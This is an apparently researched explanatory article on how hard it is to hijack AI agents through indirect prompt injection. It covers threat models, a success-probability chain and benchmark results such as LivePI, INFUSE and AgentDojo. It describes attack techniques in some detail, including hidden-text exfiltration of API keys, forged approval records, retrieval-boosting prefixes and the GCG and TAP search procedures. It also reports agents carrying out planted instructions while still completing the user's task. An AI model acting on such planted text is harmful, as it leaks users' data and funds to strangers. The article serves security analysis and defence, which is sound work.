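# How hard it is to hijack AI agents through the content they read

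## What these attacks are and what a threat model states

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in something an AI system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, and the system acts on them as if its user had given them. The main targets are agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Content that an agent reads is untrusted if someone other than its user or developer could have written it. Researchers disagree about how hard these attacks are to carry out, partly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do.

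An employee might have an AI assistant that can read her mailbox and send mail from it, and each morning she asks it to summarize her unread messages. A stranger could then send her an email that includes instructions for the assistant, asking it to forward any emails about password resets to an outside address. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) gave nearly the same example in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, and suspected that this risk was why nobody had yet built a successful email assistant despite enormous demand.

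### The agent loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes input from its environment, keeps track of state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. An agent runs on a fairly simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model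 again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

The email assistant's model first requests the unread messages. The program fetches them and adds them to the prompt, so the stranger's paragraph becomes part of the model's input and stays there. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous one, at least until the program condenses a conversation that has grown too long, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. An email that the assistant opens early can therefore still affect what it does much later.

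Developers try to keep the sources apart. In Codex, for example, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that a template joins system instructions, user requests and tool results into one continuous token sequence, with special markers between them but no architectural separation. The model therefore uses the same mechanism to process a stranger's text in a tool result and the user's request.

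In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the markers work by examining models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and found that how a passage sounded mattered far more than its label in that model. The classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the original markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text.

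The same team ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, and the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, where an agent summarised a web page, most models resisted plain fake user commands, which worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b (26%). Ye and colleagues think such resistance comes mostly from models recognising attack patterns they met in training. If they are right, low success rates on familiar attacks don't reliably predict how models will handle unfamiliar ones, whereas protection should carry over if models have instead learned to track where text comes from.

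### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" predates most AI agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could replace the translation task with another. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with reporting the flaw to OpenAI earlier, in May 2022. The term alludes to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programs can reliably prevent this by passing the query and the user's data to the database separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

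In those early cases the attacker was the person typing, which is direct injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the user is innocent and the attacker takes no part in the conversation. The paper demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications built on GPT-4. It also classified the ways an attacker can deliver the injected text, which include leaving it on a page or in a code repository for a system to retrieve, sending it by email, and tricking users into pasting it in themselves. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

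By Willison's definition, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to get past the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreaker is usually the user, asking for something the model would normally refuse. The stranger in the email example asks the assistant to forward mail, which is an ordinary task, and the request is a problem only because it comes from the wrong person. According to the vendor Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of AI security threats, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Figures published as "prompt injection" can therefore mix two different problems.

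*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) argues that text should count as an indirect injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. Most definitions instead assume that the planted text gives an order. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains no command but asserts that the authorised total is $1,074.99. If the agent believes it, the buyer gets the larger amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie in the same place would be misinformation, not an injection.

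This wider definition affects the measurements. Across five models, a defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of attacks that try to give the agent an objective to 2.4%, but attacks that make false claims still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

### The parts of a threat model

A success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do. A threat model states this, and it has six parts.

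| Part | What it settles | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which action the attacker wants | Password-reset emails go to an outside address |
| Write access | Where the attacker can put text | The body of an email, and nowhere else |
| Access to the model | Its weights (white-box) or only its responses (black-box) | Black-box |
| Knowledge of the task | Whether the attacker knows what the user will ask | A guess that she will ask about new mail |
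| Number of tries | How many attempts, and what the attacker learns from each | A few emails, with no view of the assistant's actions |
| Test of success | What must have happened for the attack to count | The messages have left the mailbox |

Researchers agree most about the attacker's write access. They usually confine the attacker to content that reaches the agent through its tools, often a single item. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that put injected text only in places any malicious actor could reasonably reach. Gray Swan also required each place to hold text of any length, so an email body qualifies, but a calendar title or a product rating often would not.

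Threat models vary much more in what they assume the attacker knows. Hofer and colleagues follow a convention from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the whole design of the system, including its tools and prompt templates. They distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task from one who must write a universal attack, a single text meant to work whatever the user has asked. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with no access to the system prompt, the user's instruction or the weights. Access to the weights does not always help. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues' black-box search succeeded in 45.2% of cases, against 24.1% for a white-box method that used the model's gradients. They attribute the gap to unstable optimisation within a reasonable computing budget.

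The number of attempts an attacker gets is easy to overlook. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) allows one attempt per test case but lets the attacker read the user's instruction first. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the agent's earlier responses inform later attempts, which makes the attack adaptive. Chen and colleagues' attacker may know little at first, but it can watch the agent's visible actions and revise the text over repeated runs. The stranger writing to the employee can't watch the assistant work in her mailbox. If anyone can buy the assistant, however, he could practise on his own copy, which makes the assumption that an attacker can observe and revise more realistic.

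Finally, a threat model must define success. In *CounterSteer* (2026), an attack succeeds if the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, or makes a legitimate call with attacker-chosen content in a targeted field. The paper separately tallies injected text that leaks into other calls and does not count it as a compromise. Hofer and colleagues use AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat tools. A program checks afterwards whether the attacker's action happened, such as an email being sent or money being transferred. This is harder for an attack to achieve than getting the model to say it will comply.

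### Five conditions and their product

Every attack of this kind has to meet five conditions.

1. Placement: the attacker gets the text into a place the agent might read. For email this takes only an address and a message that survives the spam filter. Reputable websites do not remove the problem, because, as Lawrence (2025), in *AI Injection Attacks*, observes, many of them carry comments, advertisements and snippets written by strangers.
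2. Reading: the agent takes in the text during a task. If the employee asks only about tomorrow's meetings, it may never open the message.
3. Obedience: the model acts on the text.
4. Capability: the agent's tools can do what the attacker wants.
5. No interruption: nothing stops the action before it takes effect. Lawrence mentions two things that might: a person who must approve each step, and a sandbox, meaning an isolated machine with no access to the user's data or credentials. A sandbox can also remove the capability altogether.

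The chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each condition, provided that each one assumes the conditions before it have been met:

P(success) = P(placed) × P(read | placed) × P(obeyed | read) × P(capable | obeyed) × P(not stopped | capable)

The vertical bar means "given", and each term after the bar takes everything earlier in the chain for granted.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the stranger's email has a 90% chance of passing the spam filter and a 50% chance of being in a batch that the assistant reads in full. The model obeys such text 4% of the time. The assistant can send mail to anyone, so capability is 100%, and an outgoing-mail check misses half of all suspicious messages. The attack's chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.9%, less than a quarter of the 4% obedience rate. If the same email went to 1,000 employees with this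 setup, it would succeed nine times on average.

If the employee must approve every outgoing message and approves one bad request in ten, the result falls to 0.18%. If instead the assistant can send mail only inside the company, capability for this goal is zero, so the product is zero no matter how likely the model is to follow malicious instructions. Limits on permissions work this way. Formal schemes for rating feasibility also weigh similar factors.

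But repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. At 0.9% per email, a hundred independent emails to the same person would give a 60% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one message will probably catch near-copies, so 60% is too high for an attacker who keeps sending the same message. An attacker who learns from each failure might do better.

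The text that a model is most likely to obey may also be the text that a spam filter is most likely to catch. If the obedience rate comes from one study and the rate of passing the filter comes from another that used different messages, multiplying them may not give the success rate of any real attack.

Published attack success rates mostly measure the middle of the chain. Gray Swan's test for the Beam report replayed recorded agent sessions from the point of injection, which assumes that the attacker's text has already been placed and read. Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker cannot ensure that a run reaches the decision under attack, so they pair each attack with a task that does reach it and measure the effect from there. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it leaves out how often a real attacker would get that far. For the same text, the same model and a single attempt,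 the success rate in a real deployment should be no higher than the laboratory figure. A better-written text or more attempts could raise it above that.

### Dependencies

Agents that write software also install other people's code, which gives attackers another way in. A dependency is third-party code that a program installs and runs. It usually comes from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, where almost anyone can publish. Many packages can include an install script, a set of commands that runs automatically during installation. In a dependency attack, someone gets malicious code into a package to compromise those who install or run it. Chu's survey puts such supply-chain attacks in a different layer of the agent from prompt injection, and the mechanisms do differ at one important step. Once installation begins, the computer runs the install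 script exactly as written, so the attacker does not need a model to obey any instructions.

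## The case that agents are easy to hijack in many settings

Planted text, unlike an install script, works only if the model obeys it. People who think agents are easy to hijack consider this a weak obstacle. They argue that an attacker only has to write something where an agent will read it, without finding a flaw in any software, because the model can't reliably tell data from instructions.

In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He was responding to an attack on ChatGPT by a researcher named Bargury, who shared a document with a victim's Google Drive. The document looked like a company policy on meetings but also contained 300 words of instructions in white, size-one type. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden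 instructions directed it to search the Drive for API keys, which programs use as passwords to online services, and add them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the server that hosted it. The attack relied on file sharing, Drive search and image loading, which are ordinary features that worked as their developers intended.

### No firm boundary between data and instructions

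Schneier's claim rests on the fact that whatever an agent reads joins the user's request in the same prompt. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) points out that a developer can add a note saying the material is for information only, but the note is just more text, so it may not work. Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply the same reasoning to other proposed fixes, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. Attackers can write their own delimiters if developers use them to mark off untrusted text, and can claim a higher rank if developers rank instructions by source.

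*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model processes a malicious instruction in a document with the same authority as a system command. That claim is too strong for current models. If it were true, instructions planted in emails and files would nearly always work, but most of them fail in the tests described below. The article advises defenders to assume that hostile text will reach the model and to concentrate on limiting the damage, which makes sense even if only some attacks succeed.

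The same article describes two demonstrations of how little an attacker may need. In one, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, a place that Gray Swan's test for the Beam report would often have excluded. When the victim asked about his upcoming meetings, Google's assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of him. In the other, a malicious email made an assistant copy the attacker's text into messages it drafted, and the text spread to other people's assistants when the victim sent those messages.

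It is an open question whether future models could have a firm boundary. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan call general safeguards impossible with today's models. But they also say that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

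The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has taken a similar position for years. In August 2023, its data scientist Martin R warned in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that no failsafe measure would remove the risk of prompt injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the agency, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection, which they already know how to prevent.

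Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. A carelessly written program builds the database query by putting the visitor's input between two quotation marks. If a visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of what he typed as part of the command. He might then be able to list every customer's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer first sends the database the command, with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure and only then takes in the name, as a value to compare with its records, so nothing the visitor types can change the structure. This works just as well against new attacks, because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile input.

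Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A developer can put the user's request and a stranger's email in separate fields, but the model predicts each token from all the text together. David C says there is only ever the "next token", and describes current defences, such as training models to prioritise instructions over data, as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

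A second difficulty would remain even if data had a separate channel. The database only has to compare the customer's name with other names, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, so the email must be able to affect the output. Schneier argued in an essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, that letting data change what the system does is a large part of what makes language models useful, and that it also makes injection possible. Users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds, such as those in an installation guide, which it could not do if it had to ignore every instruction in a document.

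David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges for him. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts they can fully fix this one, and he recommends using conventional code to constrain what the system can do. He fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection peaked because so many websites had adopted databases without protecting them.

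He says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he expects that attackers will usually have to refine their text before it works. The missing boundary means that developers can't rule attacks out, but the case also depends on measurements of how often attacks succeed.

### LivePI: attacks on a working OpenClaw installation

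*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its owner's machine and take requests through chat apps. Most earlier benchmarks simulated the agent's surroundings. For *LivePI*, the team installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it a real browser, a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They also created a folder of invented personal files that it could leak.

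The attacker had five possible goals: sending out information about wallet files, switching off the firewall and automatic updates, running a script from an attacker's repository, forwarding a summary of private email, and transferring cryptocurrency. Zhao and colleagues combined these goals with seven places to put the attack and twelve techniques, but kept only combinations that made sense, which left 169 cases:

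- 15 in group chats, with one message for each goal on each of the three platforms
- 150 in emails, a local to-do list and an online tutorial, with ten templates for each goal in each place
- 4 in code repositories, where the attack was in the code itself

The templates included forged approval records and checklists with the malicious task as the last item. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and the team also checked for effects such as sent emails, changed settings and wallet transactions.

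| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat groups | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local to-do list | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

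Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 17 of them in group chats or repositories. In the 150 cases with text planted in an email, a file or a web page, the failure rate depended heavily on the model. It was 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Kimi K2.5, 18.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.7% for GLM-5 and 20.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The to-do list cases also make it hard to distinguish obeying an attacker from obeying the user. The user asked the agent to complete the items on the list in order, and the attacker had added instructions to the list, so an agent that carried them out was doing roughly what its user had literally asked. It should still have refused to drain a wallet, but its failure to refuse doesn't clearly show that the model mistook data for instructions.

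The repository cases are too few to support a rate, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They also work differently, because the malicious code runs when the agent imports the package, without the model having to follow any planted text. Each case ran only once per model, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between models may be chance.

### Why every group-chat attack worked

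By default, OpenClaw lets any member of a group chat send it requests. The attacker joined the group, mentioned the agent by name and made his requests. His account had never been paired with OpenClaw and could not message it privately.

Zhao and colleagues found that the program's code gives a group member's message the role "user", the same role it gives the owner's messages, so the model received the stranger's request in the same form as a request from its owner. Text that the agent fetches with a tool, such as an email, gets the role "toolResult". OpenClaw has separate checks that reserve some tools for the owner, but they did not prevent the attacks.

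Zhao and colleagues call this one of the main causes. But they did not rerun the attacks with a different role, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from the label. The group messages were also plain requests addressed to the agent, while an attack in an email had to divert it from another task. In activation tests by Ye and colleagues, the markers made little difference to gpt-oss-20b, which is another reason to doubt that relabelling alone would solve the problem.

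All 75 attacks probably succeeded more because of OpenClaw's design than because of the language models. All five models received the same five requests through the same faulty route, so the 75 successes are repeated observations of one weakness. The attacker also typed to the agent himself, which is closer to direct injection than to planting text for an agent to find. Developers could record who sent each message and limit what strangers can request.

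Those who think agents are easy to hijack can reply that the flaw was in the default settings of a real product, and that an attacker only had to belong to a group to exploit it. They are right about that installation, but an agent with a better-designed chat connection might be harder to hijack.

In a further test with GPT-5.3-Codex, Zhao and colleagues added a filter on incoming text and a set of rules that could block a tool call or hold it for human approval. No attack succeeded, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But the team had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources that the attacks targeted, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against attacks they hadn't anticipated.

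### INFUSE: more models and longer tasks

The largest of these tests is in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks such as fixing bugs, setting up software and organising files. Each agent worked in an isolated container through Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets the model run one command per turn. The team wrote 56 attack scenarios, including stealing credentials, weakening file permissions, disabling safety checks and installing malicious packages. They planted the attack text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

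The benchmark includes 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them with no added defence. In those 26,220 runs, the average success rate across models was 19.6% according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks for traces such as altered files. The judge counted a run as compromised if the agent acted on the attacker's goal at all, even without completing it. The average gives old or small models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.2-3B, the same weight as the others, though few people would now choose them to run an agent.

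The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the 3.2% as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut many of Sonnet's runs short, and the automatic checks put its rate at 11.4%. The judge's next-lowest rate was 8.4%, for both GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 26.3%, about three times that of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, while the newer GPT-5.4 had a rate of 12.6%. The automatic checks showed a smaller improvement, from 25.8% for GPT-5 to 19.6% for GPT-5.4. Larger models were safer than smaller ones in the Llama and Gemma families but less safe in the Qwen family, where the smallest model was also from a newer generation. Across models, the correlation between attack success and scores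 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was only −0.28.

GPT-5's failures suggest why capability might not help. It often treated the planted instructions as a prerequisite for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the requested work would usually find it done. The judge and the automatic checks gave nearly the same attack success rate for GPT-5, but for GPT-3.5-Turbo the checks found less than half as many successes as the judge (7.5% against 16.8%), possibly because weaker models often start an attacker's task but fail to finish it.

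Training models to resist injection did help. Nguyen and colleagues compared two Llama models with versions that other researchers had trained this way. On a smaller set of cases, attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Marking off untrusted text with delimiters also worked better than Schneier and Raghavan's argument might suggest. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, it cut average attack success from 58.2% to 25.7%. Repeated reminders to follow only the user's original request brought it down to 14.3%. But the attackers did not rewrite their text to get round these defences, so the results provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

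The headline figure of 19.6% may be an undercount, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of 60 runs in which human reviewers thought the agent had complied, although that sample deliberately included many difficult cases. The success rate also depends on the program around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, with the same model and task, only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, since they replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once, but a rate measured with a bare command line is still a poor guide to the rate in a commercial coding agent.

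### What the researchers give the attacker

One objection to both benchmarks is that the researchers choose where the text goes and arrange for the agent to read it. This objection is largely correct in terms of the five conditions for a successful attack.

| Condition | LivePI | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Given: the team plants the text, and the attacker already belongs to the group chat | Given: the team plants the text before the run |
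| Reading | Given: the user asks for the relevant item, or the attacker addresses the agent | Mostly given: the task exposes a suitable place, but the agent may not look there |
| Obedience | Tested | Tested |
| Capability | Given: shell, email and wallet access | Mostly given: a shell, with restricted network access |
| No interruption | Mostly given: no added approval step | Mostly given: no approval step, but limits on turns and cost |

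Like most published rates, these therefore mainly measure obedience, along with the agent's ability to finish what it starts.

But the researchers also withhold some advantages that a real attacker might have. The INFUSE attacker can't see the user's request, and in both benchmarks the attacker's text is fixed, so it can't be revised after a failure. The LivePI email results average over ten templates, some of which may work much better than others, and a real attacker would want to send the best one.

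Tests that put the planted text in front of the agent skip a step that is harder for attackers in some settings than in others. An email or chat message arrives without the user looking for it, while a tutorial has no effect until someone sends an agent to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed planted text more often in the tutorial (20%) than in email (12%). But suppose an email has a 90% chance of passing the spam filter and a 50% chance of then being read, while one in a thousand users who want such a tutorial picks the attacker's. With these invented numbers, the email attack succeeds 5.4% of the time and the tutorial attack 0.02%. The case for easy hijacking is therefore strongest for agents that accept messages from strangers and can act on them without asking the user. If an agent only reads pages its user chooses, the attacker must also get the user to choose his page.

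## The case that working attacks are narrow

An attacker who plants text for an agent can't make the agent read it. He usually doesn't know what the user will ask, which model is running, what its tools are called, or how the user's files and accounts are named. People who think working attacks are narrow argue that text written with so little information will seldom reach an agent it works on. On this view, a demonstration in which the text fits both the user's request and the agent's setup is weak evidence about the risk to ordinary users.

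Zhang and colleagues argue briefly in their ethics statement that publishing their attacks should do limited harm. They call the attacks passive because the attacker "cannot control whether or when an agent reads" the planted content. They add that each attack fits the tools, records and decisions of one simulated environment, so nobody could use it on a real deployment without redesigning it. They measured neither point, and the redesign might not take long, since Claude Code drafted the cases under the researchers' rules, although the researchers reviewed and revised its work at every stage.

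In many published tests, the attacker doesn't face this uncertainty. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) studies injections that stay close to the user's task. The program that writes them receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and an accepted answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan. Entrants could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would see much less, and treat their success rates as an upper bound for a single turn.

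### Whether the agent finds the text

Some agents open every unread email, but an agent that searches a large collection reads only the few documents its search returns, so it may never read the text an attacker planted there.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives. In the systems studied, an embedding model turns each document and the user's question into lists of numbers, which are similar when the subjects are similar. The system then passes the documents closest to the question, five in these tests, to the language model. The researchers ran 100 ordinary questions on each of 11 standard collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and added one malicious document per question. The plain attack text never reached the top five.

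That text was an order to answer "yes" to everything, so it had little in common with any of the questions. Copying the question into it helped, but in one collection the text still reached the top five only about 20% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then looked for a short string to put in front of the attack text. Their program sampled 5,000 ten-token strings, measured how close each one brought the document to the question, and shifted its sampling towards the best fifth. After 30 rounds, the document reached the top five almost every time in most collections. With OpenAI's embedding model, this cost $0.21 per question. In a complete attack on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, one email prepared this way made a group of cooperating agents leak login keys in about 80% of trials.

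Search is therefore a weak barrier against an attacker who knows the question and the embedding model, but an outsider may know neither. The team built each string for one particular question. Strings made with the smallest Qwen3 embedding model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings made with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. But an attacker who can guess what employees tend to ask, such as how to claim travel expenses, could spend about $210 to prepare strings for a thousand wordings.

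### Attacks that change the result of the user's own task

Attackers have less to guess if they leave the user's task in place and tamper with its result. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the attackers are vendors, buyers, sellers and outside contributors to software projects, who all have a legitimate reason to supply content. They don't know the exact request or the organisation's internal records, but they can foresee which decisions their content will feed into. For example, a buyer who submits evidence in a refund dispute can expect the agent that settles the dispute to read it.

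The team wrote 90 cases and tried up to six ways of justifying the same harmful result in each. The table's examples come from a dispute over a damaged item, in which the buyer claims a larger refund than the platform's record authorises. The success rates are averages over all the cases and five models.

| What the planted text tries to change | In the refund dispute | No defence | With detection and removal |
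|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Cites a false policy on repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The expected consequences | Warns that a smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | Claims the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | Claims the recorded amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
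| The facts | Gives the larger amount as the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1. False claims about rules, options and facts worked better than openly asking for a different outcome. Restricting the agent to tool calls suited to the task only lowered the average to 15.4%, because the agent uses the same tool to pay a wrong refund as a right one.

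These results only partly support the narrow view. About five in six attacks failed, even though the researchers made sure the agent's task involved the targeted decision, which a real attacker can't do. But the attacks that worked did so without the attacker knowing the exact request, because he could infer enough from his role about what the agent would have to decide.

The rates could also be higher in practice. In every benchmark request, the user named the record or procedure that should settle the matter, and when GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted an attack, they cited that record or procedure about 99% of the time. Vaguer requests would give agents less basis for resisting an attack.

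The main limit on this kind of attack is what the attacker can gain. The dishonest buyer gains $175, and his text can't be used to get into anyone's mailbox. The gain was larger in several of the software-project cases, where the decision was whether to give an outsider more permissions.

### Two ways to search for a working text

Hofer and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker doesn't know the task or the model. They took five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four settings, which gave 80 pairs. Their main targets, all from 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5 and the small open models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

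They adapted two methods that other researchers had developed for jailbreaking. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) needs the model's weights:

1. Write the attacker's goal as a plain sentence, with 15 arbitrary tokens before it and 15 after.
2. Choose a reply that would show the attack is working, such as a sentence in which the agent agrees to do what the attacker wants.
3. Use the weights to estimate how replacing each of the 30 tokens would change the probability of that reply.
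4. Try 256 candidate replacements and keep the best.
5. Repeat for 800 steps.

The result is usually gibberish wrapped around a readable request. Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP) needs only the target's responses, and it produces ordinary prose:

1. Have one language model, the attacker model, write several injections.
2. Run the target agent on each of them.
3. Have another model score each attempt from 1 to 10, according to how far the agent's first response showed an intention to pursue the attacker's goal.
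4. Keep up to eight of the best, show the attacker model what happened, and have it write three variations of each.
5. Continue for up to five levels, or until an injection succeeds.

Both methods can produce an attack for one known task or a universal attack. If x is the attacker's text, c is everything else in the agent's prompt, and y is the response the attacker wants, a single-task attack looks for the x that maximises

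P(y | c, x).

A universal attack uses k sample tasks, each with its own prompt and desired response, and looks for one x that maximises the sum

P(y₁ | c₁, x) + P(y₂ | c₂, x) + … + P(yₖ | cₖ, x).

GCG uses these probabilities directly, while TAP uses the scores instead. In the universal version, the attacker reuses the wording around the request and inserts whatever goal he has. Hofer and colleagues developed their universal attacks on 18 pairs from office work, banking and Slack. They held out the travel tasks to test whether the attacks would work in a setting they weren't built for.

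### Not knowing the task made little difference

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one known task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |
| TAP, one known task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from text developed on open models, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's weights. The team could not run TAP on Gemma3-4B for technical reasons. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but it was also worse at users' tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attacks.

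Universal attacks, made without knowing the user's task, did slightly better on both models than attacks made for one known task. On GPT-5 they also reached more of the 80 pairs. For 30% of the pairs, at least one of four independently developed universal attacks worked, compared with about 14% for single-task attacks. This is strong evidence against one part of the narrow view, the claim that not knowing the user's task is a serious obstacle, at least for attackers who can guess the general kind of work an agent does.

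Against Qwen3-4B, the universal TAP attack worked almost as well on travel tasks as in the settings where it was developed, but against GPT-5 its success rate on travel tasks fell to zero.

The way GPT-5 failed suggests why working attacks are narrow. It mostly ignored text that claimed authority or ordered it to drop its task. The injections that worked either looked like documents the task called for, such as a bill with payment details, or presented the attacker's action as a step needed before the user's request could go ahead. Text written to pass for part of a bill would not obviously fit into a hotel booking. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped attacks that depended on it acting without the user's input.

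But the zero may overstate the effect of an unfamiliar setting, because AgentDojo's travel tasks seem hard to hijack in general. Against Qwen3-4B, simply stating the attacker's goal almost never worked on the travel tasks, but it worked about 25% of the time on the Slack tasks. Chen and colleagues tested three methods against GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time on the travel tasks, compared with up to 44.6% on the banking tasks. They suggest that the attacker's goals in banking and Slack look more like things a user might ask for.

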